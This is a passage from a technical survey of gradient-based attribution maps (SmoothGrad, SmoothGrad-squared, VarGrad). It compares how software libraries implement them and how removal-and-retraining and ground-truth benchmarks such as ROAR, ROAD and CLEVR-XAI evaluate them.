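The default also undermines the PAIR library's advice to use a colour scale from −1 to 1 when the sign matters. A default smoothed map has no negative values, so it uses only the upper half of that scale. A viewer could conclude that brightening any highlighted pixel would raise the score.

The README's main example combines SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients. With the default setting, this squares the contributions and discards their signs. Captum's README shows the same combination, but with signed output that includes a value of −1.55. One of PAIR's examples for older TensorFlow code stores a map under the name `smoothgrad_guided_backprop` but calls the function that adds no noise.

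MONAI, an open-source library for medical imaging, has a `SmoothGrad` class with the same three defaults. Its code adds up the squared gradients, takes the square root of the sum and then divides by the number of copies:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_i\!\left(x+\varepsilon^{(k)}\right)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{SGSQ}_i(x)}{n}}.$$

Dividing by $n$ inside the root would give the root mean square of the gradient, which doesn't depend systematically on the number of copies. Dividing outside makes the result smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. For a steady gradient of 2, MONAI returns 0.4 with 25 copies and 0.2 with 100. Features within a map keep the same order as in SmoothGrad-squared, because the root and the division are applied equally to every feature. But a fixed threshold chosen at 25 copies would be too high at 100. MONAI release 1.1.0 uses the same calculation.

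### Libraries with named options

Captum's `NoiseTunnel` class runs another attribution method on noisy copies of the input. The user chooses whether it returns the mean (`smoothgrad`, the default), the mean square (`smoothgrad_sq`) or the variance (`vargrad`) of the resulting attributions.

Captum's gradient method, `Saliency`, returns absolute values unless the user sets `abs=False`. If `NoiseTunnel` wraps `Saliency` and both use their default settings, it averages absolute gradients. The resulting map is unsigned and matches neither SmoothGrad nor SmoothGrad-squared.

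The table shows what a request for "SmoothGrad" returns for features A to D of the earlier four-feature example.

| Feature | Gradient samples | SmoothGrad as published | PAIR default | MONAI default | Captum with default `Saliency` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 1.5 | 3 |
| C | −2, −2, −2, −2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1, 3, 1, 3 | 2 | 5 | 1.12 | 2 |

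The published method gives B zero, while all three libraries rank it first. None of them distinguishes A from C.

Absolute values change Captum's `vargrad` option even more. B's absolute samples are all 3, so their variance is 0 instead of 9, and the feature that VarGrad ranks highest drops to the bottom. Taking absolute values never increases the variance, because it leaves the mean square unchanged and never moves the mean closer to zero. For normally distributed gradients with mean zero, it removes about 64% of the variance. The `smoothgrad_sq` option is unaffected. Passing `abs=False` through `NoiseTunnel` restores the published definitions of `smoothgrad` and `vargrad`.

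Captum's VarGrad can also be inaccurate because of rounding, since the code subtracts the squared mean from the mean square. If a gradient is about 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.1, both terms are near a million, where neighbouring values in 32-bit arithmetic are about 0.06 apart. The true variance of 0.01 is smaller than that gap, so the result may be zero or negative.

Xplique has a separate class for each statistic. The formula on its *Square Grad* page averages the squared gradients, as in Hooker and colleagues' definition, and the formula on its *VarGrad* page takes the variance of the signed gradients. Users are less likely to compute the wrong statistic by accident with Xplique than with the other three libraries.

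### Conflicting definitions in papers and documentation

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines SmoothGrad-squared as the square of the finished SmoothGrad map. It cites Hooker and colleagues for the method, but they square the gradients before averaging. The two versions differ by exactly VarGrad, because variance is the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The 2020 version ranks features in the same order as the absolute value of SmoothGrad, so squaring only increases the contrast.

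In the four-feature example, squaring afterwards moves B from first place to last and leaves D tied with A and C.

B's value is exactly zero only because its samples happen to balance. If each sample were 3 or −3 at random, the square of the average would have an expected value of $9/n$, which is 0.6 with 15 copies and 0.18 with 50. So the 2020 version keeps a little of the variance when there are few copies.

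It isn't clear which formula produced the published results. Adebayo and colleagues report that they wrote their own implementations, compared them with public ones and then used the public ones. If the public code squared the gradients before averaging them, the experiments tested SmoothGrad-squared in the usual sense, even though the paper's printed definition differs. The code needs to be checked before the results are cited as evidence about SmoothGrad-squared.

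Some citations are also misleading. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* (2021) credits all three statistics to Smilkov and colleagues, who defined only the signed mean. The *VarGrad* pages of Interpreto, a library for explaining text models, and PnPXAI, another explanation toolkit, both cite the unrelated variational-inference paper.

Interpreto's *SquareGrad* page describes the method first as computing "the variance of input gradients" and then as averaging their squares. The two quantities are equal only when the mean gradient is zero. Interpreto also multiplies gradients by the input by default, so the attributions depend on the size of the input as well as the model's sensitivity to it.

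Interpreto's documentation suggests that high VarGrad values may mark places where an explanation is unreliable. Image researchers usually interpret the same values as importance. Interpreto's interpretation fits the formula alone better, since VarGrad measures only how much the gradient varies.

### Noise, variance divisors and colour channels

Even with the same formula, two maps can differ because of their settings.

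| Software or study | Noisy copies | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 25 | 15% of the input range |
| MONAI | 25 | 15% of the input range |
| Captum | 5 | 1.0 |
| Xplique | 50 | 0.2 |
| Interpreto | 10 | 0.1, added to word embeddings |
| PnPXAI's *VarGrad* | 20 | 0.1 |
| Seo and colleagues | 50 | 0.025 |
| Adebayo and colleagues (2020) | 50 | 15% of the input range |

The first six rows list defaults. Hooker and colleagues attributed their choice of 15 copies to the SmoothGrad paper, although Smilkov and colleagues used 50 in that paper to illustrate the effect of noise.

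A noise level can only be judged against the scale of the input. Xplique recommends about 20% of the input range, so its default of 0.2 suits inputs between 0 and 1 but not inputs between −1 and 1, for which 20% is 0.4. Captum's default of 1.0 equals the entire range of an image with values between 0 and 1, and would put about 62% of the noisy copies of a mid-grey pixel outside the valid range. For ImageNet photographs standardised in the usual way, with values from about −2.1 to 2.6, the same default is a reasonable 21% of the range. Captum's README example uses 0.02.

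Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) observe in *AdaptGrad* that users often set the noise level by hand or by a rule of thumb. They link some of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to samples outside the valid range.

MONAI scales the noise to each image's range of values, so a faint scan with values between 0.4 and 0.6 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, while a scan that spans 0 to 1 gets 0.15. The two maps are therefore computed over neighbourhoods of different sizes.

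The noise level has a large effect on VarGrad, whose leading term is proportional to $\sigma^2$. For inputs between −1 and 1, the 2020 setting is $\sigma = 0.3$, which is 12 times the level that Seo and colleagues used. If both studies scaled their inputs this way, the leading term would be 144 times as large in the 2020 study for the same network and image. PnPXAI's automatic tuning can set the noise level to zero, which makes VarGrad zero for every feature.

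The variance divisor, $n$ in Captum and $n-1$ in Xplique, matters less. The 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues that introduced VarGrad doesn't specify the divisor, the number of copies, or the noise level. With Captum's default of five copies, dividing by $n-1$ would make every value 25% larger.

Each pixel in a colour image has three gradients, one per channel, and software differs in whether and how it combines them. PAIR's greyscale display adds the absolute values of the channels, while its signed display adds the values themselves. Xplique averages the channels by default for SmoothGrad, so values of 2 for red and −2 for green cancel. Its VarGrad documentation also specifies the mean, but the version described in an earlier copy of that page has no such option and keeps the channels separate.

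Combining channels can also change the order of pixels in MONAI's maps. Suppose one pixel has SmoothGrad-squared values of 9, 0 and 0 in its three channels and another has 4, 4 and 0. Adding these values ranks the first pixel higher, 9 to 8. MONAI takes square roots first, which gives 3, 0 and 0 for the first pixel and 2, 2 and 0 for the second, so adding its values ranks the second pixel higher, 4 to 3.

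For display, PAIR also clips the highest values at a chosen percentile. Smilkov and colleagues found the 99th sufficient. Clipping a 224 by 224 map at the 99th percentile gives about the top 500 pixels the same value, so a test that removes pixels in order of importance should use the unclipped map.

### How many copies a variance needs

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 copies, but they were judging averages by eye. A variance is harder to estimate than the mean of a fairly steady gradient. If the gradient samples are independent and normally distributed with true variance $v$, and $s^2$ is their sample variance with divisor $n-1$, then $(n-1)s^2/v$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. That distribution has mean $n-1$ and variance $2(n-1)$, so the standard error of $s^2$, as a fraction of $v$, is

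$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n-1}}.$$

If a gradient component is normally distributed across the noisy copies of an input, the relative standard error of its VarGrad estimate is √(2/(n − 1)) for n copies. This is 71% with Captum's default of 5 copies, 38% with 15, 29% with 25, 20% with 50 and 8% with 300. Reducing it to 10% takes 201 copies.

Errors of this size can change rankings. Suppose one feature's true variance is 1.5 times another's and their samples are independent. VarGrad would put them in the wrong order about 23% of the time with 15 copies and 8% of the time with 50. In practice, features share the same noisy copies, so their errors may be correlated and the actual percentages may be higher or lower.

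SmoothGrad-squared is more stable than VarGrad when the gradient has a consistent direction. For normal samples with mean 2 and variance 1, its standard error with 15 copies is 22% of its value, compared with 38% for VarGrad. When the mean is zero, the two methods have nearly the same error.

Gradients in ReLU networks may not be close to normally distributed. For a single ReLU unit on its boundary, where copies activate it half the time, the error of VarGrad with 50 copies is 3%. If copies activate the unit only 1% of the time, the error is about 139%, and there is a 61% chance that no copy activates it, which makes both SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad zero. The formula for normal gradients is therefore only a rough guide, and recomputing the map with new noise is a better check on a real network.

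### Identifying a map

A small test function can show which statistic a piece of software computes. Let $f(x) = -2x_1 + x_2^2/2$, with the input at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The gradient for $x_1$ is always −2, and the gradient for $x_2$ equals the noise in $x_2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 copies, the expected results are approximately:

| Statistic | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | −2 | 0 |
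| Mean of absolute gradients | 2 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 4 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, squared afterwards | 4 | 0.01 |
| MONAI default | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| VarGrad | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of absolute gradients | 0 | 0.36 |

Every row is different, so one run is enough to identify the statistic.

Readers of a paper usually can't run such a test, so the paper has to state the formula, including the order of squaring and averaging and any absolute values, roots or divisors. It also has to state which score the maps explain, since logits and probabilities can give different maps. It should give the number of noisy copies, the noise level with the range of the preprocessed input, and the treatment of colour channels and extreme values. If it names a library, it also has to give the version and settings, because defaults change. *Xplique*, for example, had three releases in February 2026, according to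 its piwheels page.

A short description can be sufficient, such as "VarGrad of the gazelle logit; variance of signed gradients with divisor $n-1$; 50 copies; $\sigma = 0.4$ for inputs between −1 and 1; mean over colour channels; no clipping; Xplique 1.4.0."

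## Evidence from removing pixels and retraining

The best-known experimental evidence for SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad comes from a test called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). ROAR first appeared in *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates* (2018), the workshop version of the benchmark paper that Hooker and colleagues published in final form in 2019. They found that removing the pixels ranked highest by these two unsigned methods lowered the retrained model's accuracy far more than removing random pixels. Removing the pixels ranked highest by plain gradients or SmoothGrad usually lowered accuracy less than random removal did. Later work suggests that part of this difference comes from how the test ranks negative values.

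### How ROAR works

If a map highlights the pixels that reveal the class, a network trained without those pixels should classify poorly. ROAR tests this in four steps.

1. Train a classifier on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels of each image from the highest attribution to the lowest.
3. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the mean value of each colour channel.
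4. Train a new classifier from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A lower final accuracy counts as a better map.

Retraining is needed because the original classifier was never trained on images full of blank pixels, and may fail on them even if the missing pixels were unimportant. On ImageNet, replacing a random 90% of the pixels cut the original network's accuracy from about 77% to 0.5%. A new network trained on such images reached about 64%, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

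Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new network can learn from pixels that the original network ignored. Suppose either of two pixels is enough to identify the class, and the original network uses only one of them. A correct map ranks that pixel first, but removing it doesn't reduce accuracy after retraining, because the new network can use the other pixel. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem for simple decision rules with redundant features. They said that recomputing the maps after each retraining would solve it, but considered this unnecessary for deep networks and too computationally demanding at their scale. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the removed pixels add to what the remaining pixels provide, which is only indirect evidence about the original network.

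### The results from 2019

The experiments used ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, Food101 and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird photographs. Hooker and colleagues removed 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks on each altered dataset. They computed the maps for the logit of the predicted class, using 15 noisy copies for the noise-based methods. Average accuracy on ImageNet was 76.68% with no pixels removed and still 63.53% with 90% removed at random, probably because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

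These are the average accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

| Pixels removed according to | 10% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.7 | 63.5 |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.9 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 72.9 | 66.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 69.4 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad | 69.2 | 10.4 |

The Sobel filter marks edges in the image without using the network. With 90% of the pixels removed, plain gradients did worse than both this filter and random choice, and averaging them with SmoothGrad did even worse. Removing the pixels chosen by SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points relative to removing random pixels. This gap was much smaller when the test removed only 10% of the pixels.

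The results of the two unsigned methods sometimes differ more. On Food101 with 70% of the pixels removed, accuracy was 39% for SmoothGrad-squared and 52% for VarGrad. On Birdsnap with 90% removed, VarGrad did slightly better, with 9% against 12% for SmoothGrad-squared. The two maps nearly coincide only where the squared mean gradient is small, which Hooker and colleagues thought was common. The gap on Food101 suggests that the squared mean gradient was large enough there to change many pixel rankings.

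The same pattern appeared with other attribution methods in place of the gradient. On ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed, accuracy after retraining was 68% for Integrated Gradients alone, 29% for its mean square over noisy copies and 25% for its variance. For Guided Backprop, which modifies backpropagation to block negative signals at ReLU units, accuracy was 70% alone, 16% with the mean square and 15% with the variance. Averaging the signed values helped Guided Backprop on Birdsnap, lowering accuracy from 60% to 48%, but the mean square and the variance both lowered it to 5%.

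### Squaring without averaging

SmoothGrad-squared differs from a plain gradient map by discarding the sign and combining many noisy copies. To separate these two changes, Hooker and colleagues squared single estimates without adding noise or averaging. Squaring one gradient ranks the pixels in the same order as taking its absolute value, so this control changes only the treatment of the sign.

Squaring improved all three underlying methods, but only to slightly better than random. Guided Backprop improved most, by 8.4 percentage points when 90% of pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues inferred that the size of an estimate may matter more than its direction, and that a negative value may be as important as a positive one. They also concluded that squaring alone could not explain the large gains from averaging squared estimates.

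The control leaves out one comparison that matters for SmoothGrad-squared. The table shows what they reported for ImageNet at 90% removal:

| Statistic | Ranked with its sign | Ranked by size |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 66.8% | Slightly below random removal's 63.5% |
| Mean over noisy copies | 70.1% | Not reported |
| Mean square over noisy copies | Has no sign | 11.1% |
| Variance over noisy copies | Has no sign | 10.4% |

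The results don't include the absolute value of the finished SmoothGrad map. Taking the absolute value only discards the sign, while SmoothGrad-squared discards the sign and also adds the variance. If the absolute-value map also gave an accuracy near 11%, the variance would contribute little to the 59-point difference between SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-squared. If it gave an accuracy near 60%, the variance would account for most of the difference. Without this comparison, the difference isn't evidence for either explanation over the other.

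### Negative pixels that stay in the image

ROAR removes pixels from the highest signed value to the lowest, so strongly negative pixels go last. If three pixels have attributions of 5, 0.1 and −5, removing two leaves the pixel with −5. That pixel influences the score as much as the first one, and a new network can learn from it. Cai and colleagues call this the "Sign issue" and argue that it distorts ROAR's evaluation of signed maps. Unsigned maps are unaffected because their lowest-ranked pixels have the values closest to zero.

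The 2019 study contains strong indirect evidence for this, because Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keep and retrain (KAR). KAR keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so a higher accuracy counts as better. Keeping the top 10% in KAR and removing the top 90% in ROAR both leave a tenth of the image, taken from opposite ends of the ranking. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

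| Ranking | Food101, top tenth left | Food101, bottom tenth left | Birdsnap, top tenth left | Birdsnap, bottom tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 68.1 | 68.4 | 37.2 | 38.1 |
| Plain gradient | 78.8 | 78.4 | 57.5 | 56.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 83.3 | 83.1 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| SmoothGrad-squared | 73.1 | 8.3 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 74.2 | 15.7 | 55.0 | 9.2 |

The top and bottom tenths of SmoothGrad's ranking are almost equally informative, and both are far more informative than a random tenth of the pixels. On Food101, a network trained on the bottom tenth came within 1.5 points of the 84.5% accuracy reached with complete images. We would expect this if the bottom tenth holds strongly negative pixels, but it would be very surprising if those pixels were unimportant. SmoothGrad's poor ROAR result therefore doesn't show that the method fails to find informative pixels.

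In the same table, on both datasets, the top tenth of pixels from each unsigned method was less informative than the top tenth from either signed map. On ImageNet, retraining on only SmoothGrad-squared's top tenth gave 63.3% accuracy, about the same as a random tenth, while the plain gradient's top tenth gave 67.6%. VarGrad's figure was 53.4%, but this may be a misprint, since the two unsigned methods were within 0.1 points of each other when the test kept 30% of pixels.

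One possible reason is how the pixels are spread out. Hooker and colleagues observed that unsigned maps seem to pick out whole objects. Neighbouring pixels contain much repeated information, so keeping a tenth of the image in one compact patch may preserve less than keeping a tenth scattered across it. Removing a large patch, however, leaves no nearby pixels from which a network could infer the missing ones. Some of the unsigned methods' success in ROAR may therefore come from removing connected regions. One could test this by removing similarly shaped patches chosen without the network, for example from the centre of every image. The random and Sobel rankings don't provide that control.

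#### The theorem about shared features

Cai and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about features that two classes share. Suppose a feature occurs in images of classes A and B but is better evidence for B. A signed map may give it a positive value in images of B and a negative value in images of A. Removing the highest-ranked pixels then deletes the feature from images of B but leaves it in images of A, so its presence now identifies class A.

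For example, a dataset might have ten classes of 100 images each, with the feature in 50 images of A, 80 images of B and no others. Before removal, 50 of the 130 images with the feature, or 38%, belong to A. After removal, only the 50 images in A still have it. The mutual information between the feature and class A, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, rises from 0.07 to 0.19 bits.

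The theorem's claim that this information always increases is too strong. Suppose there are three classes of 100 images, and the feature occurs in 10 images of A, all images of B and none of the third class. Before removal, the feature is useful mainly because its presence makes A less likely. Removing it from B reduces its information about A from 0.13 to 0.05 bits, even though the example meets the theorem's stated conditions. The proof uses a first-order Taylor approximation that is accurate only if few images lose the feature. The conclusion still holds whenever the feature is at least as common in A as in the other classes taken together.

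Negative values can also arise from the softmax, because a feature can raise a class's logit and still lower its probability. Cai and colleagues use this case to show that negative values on the object need not mean the map is wrong. But the softmax effect cannot explain the 2019 results for plain gradients, because those maps were computed from logits.

Even without either mechanism, a gradient map can have negative values on an object, because the sign can depend on whether the object is light or dark. The lowest-ranked pixels in a SmoothGrad map may include the parts of the object that would strengthen the prediction if they were darker.

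### Ranking by size and keeping instead of removing

Cai and colleagues propose two ways to avoid the problem. One is to remove pixels in order of absolute attribution, which they write as |ROAR|. The other is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and retrain, which is the KAR test renamed KEAR. Hooker and colleagues had said that KAR distinguished poorly between methods because its accuracies fell in a narrow range. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR appeared to distinguish between them so well partly because the 2019 study compared signed maps with unsigned ones.

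Their own ROAR experiments reproduced the poor results for signed maps. With the highest-ranked 90% of features removed, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random removal on three datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, accuracy was 84.2% after removal by SmoothGrad's ranking and 63.3% after random removal. Keeping only SmoothGrad's top tenth gave 83.5%, so here too the top and bottom tenths were about equally informative. The difference was larger on MNIST, where the bottom tenth gave 89.3% and the top tenth 97.3%.

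KEAR ranked Integrated Gradients first, SmoothGrad second and plain gradients third on all three datasets. Cai and colleagues had expected this order on theoretical grounds, and they take the agreement as support for KEAR. That support is limited, because such a test is meant to check whether those expectations are correct.

To save computation, they also replaced full retraining with fine-tuning of the classification head, the last layer of the network, on 10% of the training images. They report that this is about 100 times faster than KEAR. One version of this test removes features by absolute attribution, and for SmoothGrad it takes the absolute value after averaging. It therefore tests the map that the 2019 study left out, though not with full retraining. The resulting accuracies, in per cent, were as follows, with lower values better:

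| Network, dataset and share removed | Random | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 50% | 38.1 | 27.7 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, 90% | 13.0 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet, 50% | 45.4 | 49.2 | 24.1 |
| Swin transformer, ImageNet, 90% | 8.0 | 13.1 | 3.1 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST, 90% | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, 90% | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
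| EfficientNet, STL10, 90% | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 |

On ImageNet, SmoothGrad ranked by size did better than random removal and a single gradient for both networks. At 50% removal, its advantage over random removal was about 20 points. On the three smaller datasets, averaging didn't improve on the single gradient, and on CIFAR-10 neither map beat random removal.

These numbers can't directly fill the gap in the 2019 table, because fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the rest of the network unadapted to the altered images. Accuracy after removing 90% of pixels at random was 13% in this test, compared with 64% after full retraining in the 2019 study. The low accuracies for SmoothGrad may therefore partly reflect how badly its removals disturb the frozen layers.

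Even so, the results show that SmoothGrad's position below random removal in the 2019 ranking is not good evidence that averaging gradients produces an uninformative map, because the test left the map's strongly negative pixels in place. Some of the advantage of SmoothGrad-squared over SmoothGrad probably comes from discarding the sign. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, because single gradients ranked by size only slightly beat random removal. Combining noisy copies must also have contributed to the very low accuracies of the unsigned methods.

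Cai and colleagues tested neither SmoothGrad-squared nor VarGrad, so they did not measure whether the variance improves a ranking that already ignores signs. Measuring that would require full retraining with SmoothGrad-squared, VarGrad and the absolute value of SmoothGrad, all computed from the same noisy gradients.

### What the removed area reveals

The shape of the removed area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, and ROAR replaces it with a uniform colour. The new network can then solve the task by looking at which side is blank, so accuracy stays high and the good map scores badly.

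Rong and colleagues describe this leak with mutual information. Write $C$ for the class, $M$ for the mask of removed pixels and $x'$ for the altered image. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C\mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C\mid x').$$

The left-hand side is the class information available to the new network. The first term on the right is the information in the image once we know the mask, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the fill colour makes the mask visible in the altered image, because the mask then adds nothing to what the image already shows. In that case, the left-hand side includes all of the mask's information.

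To measure the leak, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 masks without pixel values. Networks trained on masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for networks trained on the complete images. A high ROAR accuracy can therefore come from the mask or from negative pixels left in the image, and the 2019 results don't separate the two.

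Information leaked by the masks can only help the retrained network, so it cannot explain the low accuracies for SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad, which fell to about 10% on ImageNet. The comparison with other methods may still be unfair, because some maps can leak more information than others.

#### How the fill changes the ranking

Rong and colleagues replaced the uniform colour with noisy linear imputation, which estimates each removed pixel as a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise the filled pixels by their exact averages.

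They tested Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and in three noise-based versions: the mean, the mean square and the variance over noisy copies. They removed either the most relevant pixels first, as ROAR does, or the least relevant first. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with retraining, the methods ranked as follows:

| Fill and removal order | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Uniform colour, most relevant first | No noise, variance, mean square, mean |
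| Uniform colour, least relevant first | Mean, no noise, mean square, variance |
| Neighbour average, either order | Mean, no noise, mean square, variance |

When removed pixels were replaced with a uniform colour, the signed mean was worst in one removal order and best in the other. It was best in both orders when they were replaced with the average of their neighbours, and the two unsigned statistics were last. This last ranking reverses the 2019 result for Integrated Gradients, in which both unsigned statistics did far better than the signed mean.

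The fill explains only part of the conflict. When Rong and colleagues removed the most relevant pixels first and replaced them with a uniform colour, Integrated Gradients without noise still beat both unsigned versions on CIFAR-10. In the 2019 study, it was far behind them on all three datasets under the same kind of test. Rong and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on 32-by-32-pixel images, so the size of the images or the network may also matter.

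The neighbour average also made retraining less important. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and named the new test ROAD, for RemOve And Debias. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with about 65 minutes with ROAR.

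ROAD gave mixed results for the unsigned statistics. Rong and colleagues list the four best methods when the most relevant pixels are removed first as Integrated Gradients, its signed-mean version, and the mean-square and variance versions of Guided Backprop. But they contradict this list by saying that the variance version of Guided Backprop performs badly in both removal orders. They give exact accuracies only for the signed-mean versions and show the unsigned ones as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

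Rong and colleagues present consistency between the two removal orders as a main advantage of the new fill. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the orders rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. On Food101, it rose from −0.26 to 0.26 with retraining but fell from 0.32 to −0.03 without retraining, which is how ROAD works. They call the drop a slight decrease and note that many methods were very close together on that dataset. But a correlation of about zero means that ROAD's ranking on Food101 depends on which pixels one removes first.

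These experiments used Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop as the underlying maps, so they don't test SmoothGrad-squared or VarGrad on plain gradients. They show that the benefit of taking a mean square or a variance depends on the map, the dataset and how removed pixels are filled in, so the 2019 gains may not carry over to other settings.

### Other retraining studies

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) used retraining to compare the pixels that gradients rank highest with those they rank lowest. They found that the gradients of ordinary networks tend to highlight features that don't distinguish the classes, while the gradients of networks trained to resist small adversarial changes to the input highlight features that do. The weak ROAR results for plain gradients may therefore depend on how the explained network was trained,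 as well as on how the gradients' signs are treated.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing individual pixels. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another and hardly at all in a third. One map assigns the pixels 1, 2 and 0, and another assigns them 2, 1 and 0. The first map matches the difference between the images, but ROAR gives both maps the same result because a network can tell the images apart until both informative pixels are removed.

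Their alternative subtracts the attribution map from the image and uses a generative model to make the result look natural again before retraining. They tested SmoothGrad but neither unsigned variant. The procedure doesn't suit unsigned maps, because subtracting a map with no negative values can only lower pixel values, whether those pixels raise or lower the score.

ROAR is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to CIFAR-10 and reports an accuracy of about 30% after removing half the pixels, ranked by its new method. Comparing this figure with the 2019 results requires knowing whether the ranking used signed or absolute values and how the test filled the removed pixels.

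## Evidence from known answers, randomised weights and perturbed inputs

ROAR evaluates a map by training a new network, which may rely on different pixels from the network the map explains. Other researchers have tested attribution maps without this step. Some generated images where they knew which object mattered, some deliberately damaged a network or its training data, and some removed pixels and recorded the original network's output. SmoothGrad-squared and VarGrad often beat the plain gradient in these tests, but by less than in ROAR. Their lead over SmoothGrad shrinks or disappears when the test ranks SmoothGrad's values by magnitude.

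### Scenes with a known answer

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. A network answers a question about a scene, such as what a small cyan sphere is made of. Only one object matters to such a question, so a good map for the network's answer should highlight that object. The network answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues explained the logit of the predicted answer and left out the questions the network got wrong.

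Each map received two scores. Mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on the object. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie on the object, where $K$ is the number of pixels the object covers. The average target object covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, so a random ranking would have a rank accuracy of about 0.03.

Mass accuracy and rank accuracy both need one non-negative number per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the colour channels, squared and unsquared gradients, five noise levels and four numbers of noisy copies, and reported the best settings for each method. Their tables therefore use the name "SmoothGrad" for two different methods. The best version for mass accuracy squared the gradients before averaging, which makes it SmoothGrad-squared, while the best for rank accuracy was ordinary SmoothGrad, with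 each pixel ranked by its largest absolute channel value.

The table gives their averages. It includes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the most accurate method in most of their comparisons, as a reference point.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Rank, large target object | Rank, complex questions | Rank, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
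| SmoothGrad (squared for mass only) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The rank column for the target object compares VarGrad with SmoothGrad ranked by size, a comparison missing from the 2019 ROAR study. SmoothGrad scored slightly higher, with 0.49 against 0.46. Squared gradients were also tried when tuning for this score and were rejected, so SmoothGrad-squared cannot have scored above 0.49. Arras and colleagues concluded that VarGrad is generally no better than SmoothGrad. However, VarGrad leads by 0.06 on large target objects.

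Mass accuracy needs more caution, because squaring can raise it without improving the ranking. Suppose a map gives 3 to a pixel on the object and 2 to a pixel outside it, so the object has 60% of the total. Squaring both values raises its share to 69%, and squaring again raises it to 84%. Arras and colleagues squared twice to produce the maps with the best mass accuracy, first squaring the gradients and then summing the squares of the channel values. Squaring raises the score only if the highest values already lie on the object, and lowers it if they lie outside.

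The results also depended heavily on the noise settings. Both noise-based methods worked best with 300 copies and a noise level of 5% of the image's range. With at most 100 copies and noise of at least 10%, they lost at least 0.10 in mass accuracy and 0.08 in rank accuracy, which removed most of their lead over the plain gradient. The defaults in PAIR's library and MONAI fall within that weaker range. Arras and colleagues chose the settings using the same masks they used to score the maps, but someone explaining an ordinary photograph has no such mask for choosing them.

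Individual images often differed widely from these averages. In one scene, the network correctly and very confidently identified the material of a large metal ball. LRP placed 98% of its map on the ball, SmoothGrad-squared 3% and VarGrad 2%. The standard deviation of mass accuracy across questions was about 0.33 for both noise-based methods and 0.17 for LRP.

These scores depend on the assumption that the network uses the object named in the question. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, where the answer can only come from the object itself, and the accuracies changed little. A network could still recognise an object's shape from its shadow, which the masks leave out. But the assumption is much safer here than for photographs, where a classifier may recognise a cow partly by the grass around it.

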